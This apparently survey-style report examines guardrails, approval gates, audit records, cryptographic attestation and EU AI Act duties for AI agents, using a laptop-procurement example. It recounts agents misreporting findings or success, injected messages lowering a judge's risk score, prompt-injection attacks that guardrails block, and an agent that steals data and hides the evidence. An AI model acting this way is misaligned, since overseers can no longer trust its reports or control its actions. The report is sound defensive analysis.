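| *E*: evidence | What each step must record | Versions of the quote, rules and model, and the manager's decision |
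| *G*: gates | Conditions that must all hold | Vendor approved, quote current, review complete |

Each gate in *G* returns 1 if its condition holds, 0 if it fails, and ⊥ if the result is unknown. The agent may act only when the transition policy has selected the step "act" and every applicable gate has returned 1:

Permit = [*δ* = act] ∧ ⋀ [*g* = 1].

An unknown result blocks the action, so the contract fails closed. Depending on the gate, the software can retry the step, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If no qualified reviewer can complete a mandatory review in time, the software must wait or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval.

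Zabolotnii contrasts separate gates with adding up risk scores, which lets a good result in one area offset a bad one in another. In an example from a software vendor's documentation, the system isolates a message when the weighted sum of three risk signals reaches 0.6. An 85% likelihood that a message is requesting login credentials adds only 0.38, so the message passes if the other signals are low. With separate gates, that signal alone could block it.

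Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. Half of the cases contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path outside the permitted folder. With the vendor's example weights and threshold, the scoring rule let through 80 of the 87 faults. The gates let through 7, and none after Zabolotnii used those failures to improve one of the detectors.

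However, a scoring rule with a much lower threshold made the same decision as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves why, for signals that are either 0 or 1. If each signal occurs on its own in at least one case, the two methods agree in every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The weights in the vendor's example are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so at a threshold of 0.25 or less, any single signal blocks the action, as a single failed gate would. The advantage of gates is that nobody can accidentally choose weights that let one risk cancel another.

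Gates can't make up for a missing detector. An OpenAI model, given the policy but not the gates, wrote another 124 test cases, 79 of them with faults. The gates let through 35 of these, but 19 of the 35 were flaws in the test set-up or faults that the detectors were not designed to catch. Excluding those, the gates missed 16 of 62 faults (26%), including passwords split across several lines. The scoring rule with the lower threshold missed the same cases.

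A separate set of 18 sequences tested what happens when circumstances change between a review and an action:

| Version of the contract | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18 of 18 |
| Assumes that a reviewer is always available | 16 of 18 |
| Accepts old checks and approvals after a change | 13 of 18 |
| Keeps no history | 12 of 18 |

Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows its specification. A later test used 72 attempts to merge code into a protected project, labelled by two sessions of a language model. The contract matched all 72 labels, but so did a conventional program that tracked the same approvals and versions. A company that already has such a program would gain little accuracy from adopting the contract's formal structure.

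### Approval and permission to proceed

In a paper from October 2026, Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval from an "allowance". An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, while an allowance is the software's permission to carry out the action now. In their example, an AI insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays in the records as a decision that was correct at the time, but the allowance ends when the new estimate arrives.

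A human approval needs the same treatment. For the laptop order, the company has to settle four details:

| Detail | Laptop order |
|---|---|
| What triggers the request | The total is above €5,000 |
| What the manager sees | The vendor, ten laptops at €620 each, the €6,200 total, today's spending with this vendor, and the competing quotes |
| What the approval covers | This vendor, these laptops, this price, and the current rules |
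| When it expires | At 18:00, or earlier if any fact it covers changes |

An approval trigger based on a judge's score is easier to manipulate than one based on a fixed amount. Zabolotnii describes a research system that paused any tool call with a risk score of at least 3 out of 10 until a person decided whether to allow it. When its developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score dropped below 3, so the system would not have asked for approval.

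The manager also has to see the facts behind the agent's recommendation. In Bhadane and colleagues' property insurance example, a document reader found three separate exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, but the agent summarised them as "one material issue" and recommended issuing the policy. A reviewer who saw only the summary would not know there were three. The paper's design therefore stores the findings as facts and the agent's summary as an assertion, so that the summary can't replace the findings. The findings may still be wrong, because the document reader can also make mistakes.

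Suppose the vendor raises the price of the laptops to €6,900 after the manager's approval. A gate that checks only whether an order above €5,000 has an approval will let the order through. Under Bhadane and colleagues' design, the approval record includes the price, so the change cancels the allowance and the gate requests a new approval. Even if the vendor goes back to €6,200, the old approval stays unusable. The software checks once more immediately before sending the order, and it must prevent any relevant change from taking effect between that check and the order.

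Software teams can have their code-hosting service cancel an approval if someone changes the code after review. Zabolotnii likewise ties each approval to specific versions of the rules, the component, and its input and output. The approval remains valid after the reviewer goes home, because the reviewer has already made the decision.

An expiry time also protects against changes that nobody has recorded, such as the vendor running out of laptops without updating its website. AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task.

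Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases through their design and through a simpler system that checked each action only once. In 15 of the cases, an approval became invalid before the action was complete.

| | Checks once | Checks again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals detected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions stopped in time | 0 | 14 |
| Actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
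| Harmless cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the fifteenth case, the facts changed after the action had gone out, and the company had to compensate for it. The comparison favours the new design because the design it was tested against could not detect later changes. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a gate that applied the current rules just before each action could detect many of the same changes. Such a gate could still miss the change in the laptop's price, because €6,900 and €6,200 fall under the same rule.

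### How carefully people review

More checking sent almost three times as many actions to a person in those cases. If each review takes three minutes, the simpler system would require about 36 minutes of review per 100 actions, and the new one about 99. Real companies would probably see fewer requests, because Bhadane and colleagues deliberately filled their test with problem cases. But a manager with an hour a day for approvals could still get more requests than they can read.

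The best measurement of reviewers' errors comes from the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which 86% of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. In the earlier example, a judge flags 67 emails, of which 18 contain personal data. If an employee reviewed the flagged emails and missed violations as often as the testers did, 15 or 16 of the 18 would still go out. An employee who knows the company's customers may do much better than a paid tester, but a company shouldn't assume that adding a person makes a decision safer.

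The experiment doesn't show why the testers missed the command. They may have grown tired of approving requests, as AWS warns, or they may not have understood what the command would do. A direct test of fatigue would give similar people different numbers of requests and compare how many planted violations they caught. The work on assurance contracts and approvals doesn't include such a test. Zabolotnii reports delays for 25 completed reviews, but the time was simulated and the reviewers were scripted. Bhadane and colleagues leave studies of reviewers' workload for later.

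Most remedies reduce the number of approval requests. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, prompts a person only after repeated blocks. Its users have far fewer requests to read, but they depend on a judge that also makes errors. With an open payment mandate, the user approves a set of limits once, so they have one document to read carefully but never see the individual purchases.

Another remedy is to avoid asking again when nothing important has changed. If the laptop approval depended on every record in the purchasing system, a colleague's order for paper would cancel it. Bhadane and colleagues tested this with five cases that contained only irrelevant changes. A version that reacted to every change reconsidered its decisions 74 times and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily, while one that reacted only to changes in the facts behind each decision did neither. This approach needs a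 complete list of those facts. If someone forgets to include the price, the gate will accept an outdated approval after the price changes.

Zabolotnii's contract limits how many orders a manager can review in a day. Further orders wait or go to another qualified reviewer. This keeps the manager from approving orders unread to clear a backlog, but Zabolotnii warns that waiting can also cause harm, such as delayed medical care. At the procurement company, a delay might leave a new employee without a laptop.

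A company can also test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a fake order that breaks an obvious rule, such as one from an unapproved vendor, and counting how many managers approve it. The gate would block the fake order whatever the manager decided, so the test would carry no risk. If most managers approved the fakes, the company could send them fewer requests and test them again to see whether the number of requests was the problem.

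## Records, audits and attestation

The gate and the manager both decide on the laptop order before it goes out. A year later, a customer or an insurer may want to know whether the company's controls worked. They did not see those decisions, so they have to rely on the company's records and on attestations by the company or an auditor.

### How an attestation differs from a guardrail

| | Guardrail | Attestation |
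|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before an action takes effect | After the date or period it covers |
| Object | One proposed action | A set of controls, or the way a company manages them |
| Author | A program, with a judge or a manager where needed | A responsible party or an auditor, who signs a statement |
| Power to prevent | Can stop the action | Cannot stop past actions, but can lead to better controls |

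An article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction. The assistant retrieves documents that the employee has no permission to see. A complete log would help investigators reconstruct the mistake, but only after the employee had read the summary. A guardrail could remove the documents before the assistant writes the summary.

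Microsoft's Foundry service separates enforcement, testing and compliance reporting. According to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from 18 November 2026, guardrails enforce controls while an agent runs. Evaluators and an automated attacker, the "AI Red Teaming Agent", test whether those controls work. A compliance dashboard shows administrators whether every agent has the controls the organisation requires. Administrators can find all the agents that violate a given policy, and developers can check which policy their agent fails.

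The required personal-data filter misses some emails, so an agent that has it can still leak personal data. The procurement company would therefore need the tests as well as the dashboard. The dashboard is also not an independent attestation, because Microsoft supplies both the controls and the tool that reports on them.

### Certificates and audit reports

Several kinds of document can support a claim that an agent is under control, and they cover very different things:

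| | What it covers | When | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | A certification body |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of a service provider's controls | One date | An accounting firm |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The design and operation of those controls | A period, often 6 to 12 months | An accounting firm |
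| AIUC-1 certificate | The controls and tested behaviour of a chosen agent | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | The scheme's owner and an auditor it accredits |
| Cryptographic attestation | Which code ran | One run or one response | The maker or operator of the hardware |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, which is how it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. The procurement company could hold one even though its agent had once ordered from an unapproved vendor, if the company had a suitable process for finding and fixing such faults.

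SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Suppose an employee switches the gate to log-only mode on 1 July. A Type 1 report on the controls as of 30 June remains accurate, although the gate no longer blocks anything. A Type 2 report on July to December could reveal the change, because the auditor must test whether the controls operated throughout the period. However, SOC 2 covers general controls, such as who can log in to a system, and it doesn't cover risks specific to agents, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

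AIUC-1 addresses risks that include prompt injection and unauthorised actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes it as a combination of adversarial testing and a structured audit. BSI audits the operational controls. Most organisations finish the process in about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

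Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. If a vendor certifies its customer-service agent, the procurement company learns nothing about the purchasing agent it wants to buy. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, and firms that compete for repeat business may examine the evidence less closely. Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much cover the company sells and how often customers make claims.

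A single control can rest on little evidence. AIUC-1 requires agents to keep logs, with a check every 12 months. According to myctrl.tools, typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or configuration, or some sample log entries. A screenshot shows that the agent can write a log, but not that the log contains every action.

Certificates can also go out of date. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. Earlier tests may not apply to the new model. Their system ties each piece of evidence to the configuration that produced it. When they switched a bug-finding agent from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to gpt-4.1, the system excluded the old model's evidence. If required evidence is missing, the verdict becomes "inconclusive", and the company's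 policy determines whether work may continue under a recorded exception.

After a policy change, the system calculated a new verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds. The measurement used existing test results, so it excludes the much longer time a company would need to test a new model.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors often check a sample, because reading every record would take too long. Suppose the procurement agent takes 100,000 actions a year and 0.1% of them, or 100 actions, violate the policy. The probability that a random sample of 60 contains at least one violation is

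1 − (1 − 0.001)^60 ≈ 5.8%.

About 94 out of 100 such audits would therefore find no violations. The table gives the probability of finding at least one for other violation rates and sample sizes.

| Actions that violate the policy | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 45.3% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 95.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

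A clean sample of 60 actions is reasonable evidence that fewer than about 5% of an agent's actions break the policy. An agent that takes 100,000 actions could still commit thousands of violations.

Auditors can do better than random sampling. They can use a program to check every order in the records against the €20,000 cap, which leaves them more time for questions that need judgement. They can also look first at likely problems, such as orders just below €5,000.

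Even a perfect audit finds violations only after they have happened. If an audit covers a calendar year and violations are spread evenly, the average violation is six months old when the year ends. By then the company may have paid for the goods, and an outsider may have read the personal data.

### What an audit can find that a gate cannot

The gate cannot check whether its rules are the right ones. An auditor who sees four €5,000 orders to one vendor in a day, all without a manager's approval, can ask whether the company meant to allow this and recommend a daily threshold.

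An audit can also establish whether the gate was switched on by comparing its decisions with the purchasing ledger. Every order in the ledger should have a matching decision. An order without one either bypassed the gate or reached the vendor while the gate was off. If the vendor delivered an order the gate had refused, that suggests the gate was in log-only mode.

The auditor can test how the gate behaves in a failure by taking a copy of the ledger offline and checking whether the gate blocks new orders. Koch and Wellbrock list deliberate faults like this as a method of assurance, along with replaying recorded actions.

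Some duties, such as ranking vendors fairly, are poorly suited to runtime enforcement because people disagree about what they mean. An auditor can read the stored reasons for a year's rankings, interview the losing vendors, and look for a pattern that no single ranking would show. Deciding whether a supplier made "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time requires a similar investigation. The auditor may reach the wrong conclusion, but can explain it and hear objections.

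### What a decision record contains

All of these checks need good records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer. The right-hand column shows what the company could record for the laptop order.

| Question | Record for the laptop order |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The full call, its result and the time |
| In what context? | Held at 14:05, approved at 16:00, checked again, then sent |
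| Did it comply with policy? | The version of the rules, the vendor's status, the day's spending and the result of each test |
| Who was responsible? | The employee who made the request, the agent and its model version, and the manager |
| Can the auditor trust the record? | A digital signature and a link to the previous record |

Context matters in an audit log because a final action can look harmless on its own. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. If the log contains only those two actions, an auditor can't see that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second version. The auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

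Nian and colleagues also prove that leaving out one necessary field can make a policy impossible to check. Suppose the company logs every order but no approvals. An order with a manager's approval and an order without one then produce identical records, so no analysis can distinguish them, however many orders the company logs.

A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, calls for logs of a model's exact input and output, the time, the user's account, the origin of the request and the model version. These fields would help an auditor reconstruct what the model wrote. They don't include the gate's decision or the policy version, so the auditor might still be unable to tell whether an order complied with the rules in force that day.

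Detailed records can create a privacy problem. If the gate blocks an email because it contains a payslip and then logs the full text, the company has made another copy of the payslip. It could restrict access to the full text and put only a hash in the general log. Because any change to the email would change its hash, an auditor who receives a copy can check that it matches the email the gate blocked.

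### How chained and signed records reveal tampering

Hashes can also link the records to each other. Each record's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the record before it:

*hₙ* = Hash(*recordₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*).

Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 50 from €6,200 to €4,900 to hide a missing approval. The record no longer matches *h₅₀*. If the employee replaces *h₅₀* as well, *h₅₁* no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

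A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from record 50 onwards. Signatures make this harder because the gate signs each record with a private key that ordinary employees can't use. Nian and colleagues rank record protection on four levels: none, append-only storage that prevents deletion and reordering, hash chains, and signatures. At the highest level, an outsider can verify the records without trusting the company's own system.

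Even with signatures, someone could delete the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. An administrator who controls the signing key could also replace the entire log. And if the vendor list was wrong when the gate read it, the signature protects incorrect information.

### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

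Many agent projects have more basic problems than missing signatures. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 findings were in the scan's highest confidence tier. The scan examined code, not log quality, so it supports the claim about records only indirectly, because logs can't be trusted if an attacker could take over the software that produces them.

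Good records need not slow an agent down much. A gate called Aegis checks each tool call and writes a signed and chained record of its decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. The records identified the program that made each call but not always everyone who had passed the task along.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With so few attacks, a gate that misses 6% of real attacks would still block all 48 about one time in twenty, even if the set were a random sample of real attacks.

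One experiment tested a way to identify which agent wrote which passage when logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's word choices, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

In a harder test that removed every agent's identifier, the method's score fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. At that level, the method would be too unreliable for assigning blame. The method also identifies only who wrote the text, so it can't recover an approval that nobody recorded.

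### Proof that a guardrail ran

A user of someone else's agent has no access to its logs and can't tell whether the promised guardrail is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with cryptographic attestation. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about the program it is running. It works as follows:

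1. The developer puts the guardrail into a program with public source code. All messages to and from the agent pass through this program.
2. The developer loads the program into the protected area, which calculates a hash of it, called the measurement *m*.
3. The developer adds the agent, whose instructions remain secret.
4. When the agent answers input *x* with response *r*, the protected area signs a document that contains *m* and Hash(*x*, *r*).
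5. The user calculates both hashes from the public code and the conversation, compares them with the document, and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. The user's check detected every change.

The protection made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server. Signing added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. A company that handles payments could easily afford the more expensive server, but the price might deter a hobbyist who offers a free agent.

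A valid proof doesn't show that the response is safe, because the system would also issue one for a harmful response that the guardrail had missed. In the experiment, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it labelled unsafe were safe.

Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer could test misleading answers against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers false advice with a valid proof attached. The agent might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the protected area, so they suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code.

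The user also has to trust the companies involved. In the experiment, Amazon operated the protected area, while Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The proof covered the program's call to that service, but not what happened on the service's computers.

For the procurement company, such a proof could confirm that a particular order had passed through a particular version of the gate. Every order could have one, whereas an audit sample covers only some orders. But the proof wouldn't cover orders placed by another route, or show whether €5,000 was a sensible threshold. Jin and colleagues suggest that researchers and users agree on which public guardrails represent best practice, since most users can't judge the code themselves.

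### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in its Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and systems that serve as safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, while one that buys laptops for the same company probably would not be.

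| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People can understand, override and stop the system | Same dates |
| Oversight in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Competent people supervise the system, and the deployer monitors it and keeps logs | Same dates |
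| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Provider | The provider collects and analyses data on performance | 2 August 2026, with little effect before the dates above |

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it. The Act doesn't specify a log format or explicitly require hash chains or signatures.

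The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires supervisors to be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In the Anthropic experiment, most paid testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. It also requires them to inform the provider and the authorities, and to stop using the system, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that audits its agents once a year should keep the logs for longer than six months, or it will have deleted half of the year's logs by the time of the audit.

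The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed most of the high-risk rules but kept the start date for Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems throughout their lifetime. According to activemind.legal's *Article 72*, the purpose of this monitoring is to evaluate whether a system still meets the high-risk requirements. Those requirements don't apply yet, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

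Systems already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. Developers often replace an agent's model, so whether the rules cover existing agents will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

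Companies also have few official standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. VDE, a German technical association, summarises a logging standard that calls for entries on routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention.

The July regulation's introductory text does list "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards against generating realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned putting an AI system on the market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

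*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that human oversight requires a record of every action an agent takes. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action may look acceptable on its own, but together they can amount to stealing the data and hiding the evidence. The post recommends an open-source tool for keeping such records. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objected that a company should first explain why it gave one agent all three permissions.

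An auditor would need a record of how the agent used its permissions, which would show what it did after an attacker's instruction reached it. The auditor would also need the reasons for those permissions, because even a complete record of the theft wouldn't explain why the agent could delete the data.

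## What a guardrail is worth to a deployment

An audit can confirm that a gate blocked what its rules forbade, but the procurement company also needs to know whether the gate was worth having. The gate prevents some losses, but it also stops some useful work, and every check costs money.

### The expected benefit of one check

With probability *q*, a proposed action violates the policy. The gate catches it with probability 1 − β, which saves the company the loss *L*. With probability 1 − *q*, the action is permitted. The gate then wrongly blocks it with probability α, and the company loses *v*, the value the action would have had. Each check costs *c*. The expected net benefit per action is therefore

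*q*(1 − β)*L* − (1 − *q*)α*v* − *c*.

The table applies the formula to two invented agents behind the same gate, with β = 10%, α = 3%, *v* = €20 and *c* = €0.05.

| | Agent that places orders | Agent that updates a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violating proposals, *q* | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Loss per violation, *L* | €4,000 | €500 |
| Losses prevented per action | €7.20 | €0.045 |
| Value lost to false blocks per action | €0.60 | €0.60 |
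| Cost of checking per action | €0.05 | €0.05 |
| Net benefit per action | €6.55 | −€0.60 |

Over 10,000 actions, the gate saves the company about €65,500 with the first agent and loses it about €6,000 with the second. For the catalogue agent, even a gate that never blocked a permitted action would lose money, because the check alone costs more than the losses it prevents. The company could use a cheaper check, or check only the riskiest actions, where violations are more common.

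The company can estimate *q*, α and β by running the gate in log-only mode and labelling samples of flagged and unflagged actions. These estimates may change once the gate starts blocking, because a blocked agent proposes different actions, as Ray's reruns suggest. Koch lists other drawbacks to measure, including delay, lost tasks, unnecessary escalations and extra review work, and warns that people will bypass a guardrail that makes an agent unusable.

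Avoided losses are harder to measure because many blocked actions would have done no harm, as in the LeanGuard experiment. The company can estimate these losses by sampling blocked actions and working out what each would have cost if it had gone ahead.

### Setting the threshold from money values

The same quantities determine when to block a particular action. If the action has a probability *p* of being a violation, allowing it costs *pL* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*v*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*v*, which rearranges to

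*p* > *v* / (*v* + *L*).

If a false block costs *v* = €20 and a violation costs *L* = €4,000, the gate should block any action with more than about a 0.5% chance of being a violation. That includes an action that is 99% likely to be harmless. With *L* = €500, the threshold rises to 3.8%, so a company whose actions carry very different risks needs several thresholds.

The rule requires the probability that an action is a violation. A judge's score alone doesn't give this, so the company first has to check how often actions with similar scores turned out to be violations.

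Which of two judges is better can also depend on the size of the loss. In Claude Code, adding the second stage of Anthropic's judge cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. If those rates applied to the procurement agent, with *q* = 0.2% and *v* = €20, using both stages would be better for violations that cost less than about €7,800, and the first stage alone would be better above that.

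Escalation adds a third option. Suppose a review takes three minutes and costs €3, and the reviewer never refuses a permitted action. Whether a review is worth the money then depends on how many violations the reviewer catches:

| Violations the reviewer catches | Range of *p* in which a review is the cheapest option |
|---|---|
| All | 0.075% to 85% |
| Half | 0.15% to 0.84% |
| 14% | None |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught a dangerous command. If its reviewers caught dangerous commands at that rate, the company would always do better to allow or block the action without asking them.

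### Average losses and the worst case

A 0.2% chance of losing €4,000 and a 0.0002% chance of losing €4 million both cost an average of €8 per action. By the formula, a gate that catches 90% of violations is worth the same in both cases, but the larger loss could bankrupt the company.

A hard cap limits the worst case without requiring an estimate of how likely it is, but it has to cover the right total. The company's third rule allows €20,000 per vendor per day, so with 40 approved vendors the agent could still spend €800,000 in one day, all in orders too small to need a manager's approval. The company therefore needs a second daily cap on spending across all vendors. If it normally spends no more than €50,000 a day, a total cap of €60,000 would block few legitimate orders.

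How long a problem goes unnoticed also matters. With a cap of €60,000 a day, the agent could spend €120,000 over a weekend when nobody is at work, so a weekly cap would also be useful.

Spending caps do not limit every kind of loss. An agent can email the customer list to a stranger without spending anything, and a €300 batch of faulty chargers could start a fire. The company can reduce the risk of a leak by capping the number of customer records that may leave in a day. The risk of a fire depends on which vendors the company chooses and whether it inspects what they deliver.

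### Why preventing losses does not create value

Without a gate, the agent's average value per action is (1 − *q*)*v* − *qL*. If 1% of the procurement agent's proposals are violations and the other numbers are as before, the agent loses the company about €20 per action without the gate and earns it about €15 with the gate. A guardrail can make an agent worth deploying when it otherwise would not be.

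Even a free, perfect gate could raise the value only to (1 − *q*)*v*, or €19.80. If the agent's permitted actions are worthless, *v* is zero and the best possible result is no loss. For example, an agent may compare laptop quotes for hours without choosing one. A guardrail can end the task after €5.00 of model time, but it cannot choose the laptops. Similarly, limits in Ye and Tan's coding experiment greatly reduced token use but did not increase the number of problems solved.

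The calculation treats each proposal as fixed, but a blocked agent may propose something better, and the gate can then raise the number of tasks the agent completes.

### Higher task success in *Reason Less, Verify More*

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured this effect on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. In 78% of failed runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. An agent that wrongly cancels a ticket may report success even though it can no longer complete the task correctly.

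The team wrote four checks in ordinary code. An agent could cancel only eligible reservations, had to follow the baggage rules, could not change the number of passengers, and had to read a record before changing it. When a check blocked a call, the database did not change and the agent received the reason.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
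| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain with gpt-4o-mini came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the rise from 46.7% to 51.7% could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8% without gates.

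In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents without gates solved it at most once in 16 runs, while agents with gates solved it every time because the gate checked the booking rather than the customer's claims. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent's actions, and the agent failed all five runs.

The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but removing it from a five-gate version lowered success by only 2 points, so its exact contribution is uncertain.

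Under the threshold formula, the baggage gate is worth keeping only if a violation costs more than 20 times as much as a false block, because its 40 false blocks cost 40*v* and its 2 correct ones saved 2*L*. An airline probably loses much less than that when it undercharges for a suitcase. At the procurement company, where *L* is 200 times *v*, a gate with the same record would be worth keeping.

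Gates did not help with eight retail tasks, whose tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be chance, and a programming error also made the gate block some corrected attempts. A company should therefore find out which rules its purchasing system already enforces before it pays for a second check.

The positive result comes from a single airline policy, and the team evaluated the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the repeat shows only that the gain did not come from a lucky set of runs. The explanations given with refusals may also have contributed to the gain. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because the team did not repeat it and the data are compatible with a gain anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may propose fewer violations for a gate to catch.

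### Stopping an agent or correcting it in *ToolSafe*

A judge that makes mistakes can also raise task success if the agent can correct itself. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to take the user's request, the history and the proposed tool call as input. It predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the call results from an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. A second component, TS-Flow, returns the judge's reasoning to the agent, which can then propose another call.

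The team tested agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B against injected instructions in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. The table gives the average over six combinations of agent and attack.

| Response to a flagged call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 69.6% | 33.5% |
| Stop the run | 4.2% | 26.8% |
| Return the judge's reasoning | 5.0% | 40.3% |

Stopping the run reduced task completion in all six combinations, while returning the reasoning increased it in all six. Both versions used TS-Guard, but the one that stopped the run also filtered the agent's inputs with a second model, which may have contributed to the difference in task completion.

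Mou and colleagues summarise their results as a 65% reduction in harmful calls and a gain of roughly 10% in completed tasks. The 65% matches the average percentage-point drop in the attack success rate. The guardrail prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gain in completed tasks averaged about 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.2 to 15.9.

Much of the benefit came from the explanation. In one test with the Qwen agent, returning only a safety rating left task completion at about 52%, the same as without a guardrail, and 26% of attacks succeeded. Returning the full reasoning raised task completion to 58% and lowered the attack success rate to 7%. The judge's quality also mattered. TS-Flow usually reduced task completion when the team used either of two other judges.

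We can calculate α and β for several judges from their published accuracy figures on 1,220 labelled AgentDojo steps. The last column applies those rates to the procurement agent, with *q* = 0.2%, *L* = €4,000, *v* = €20 and *c* = €0.05.

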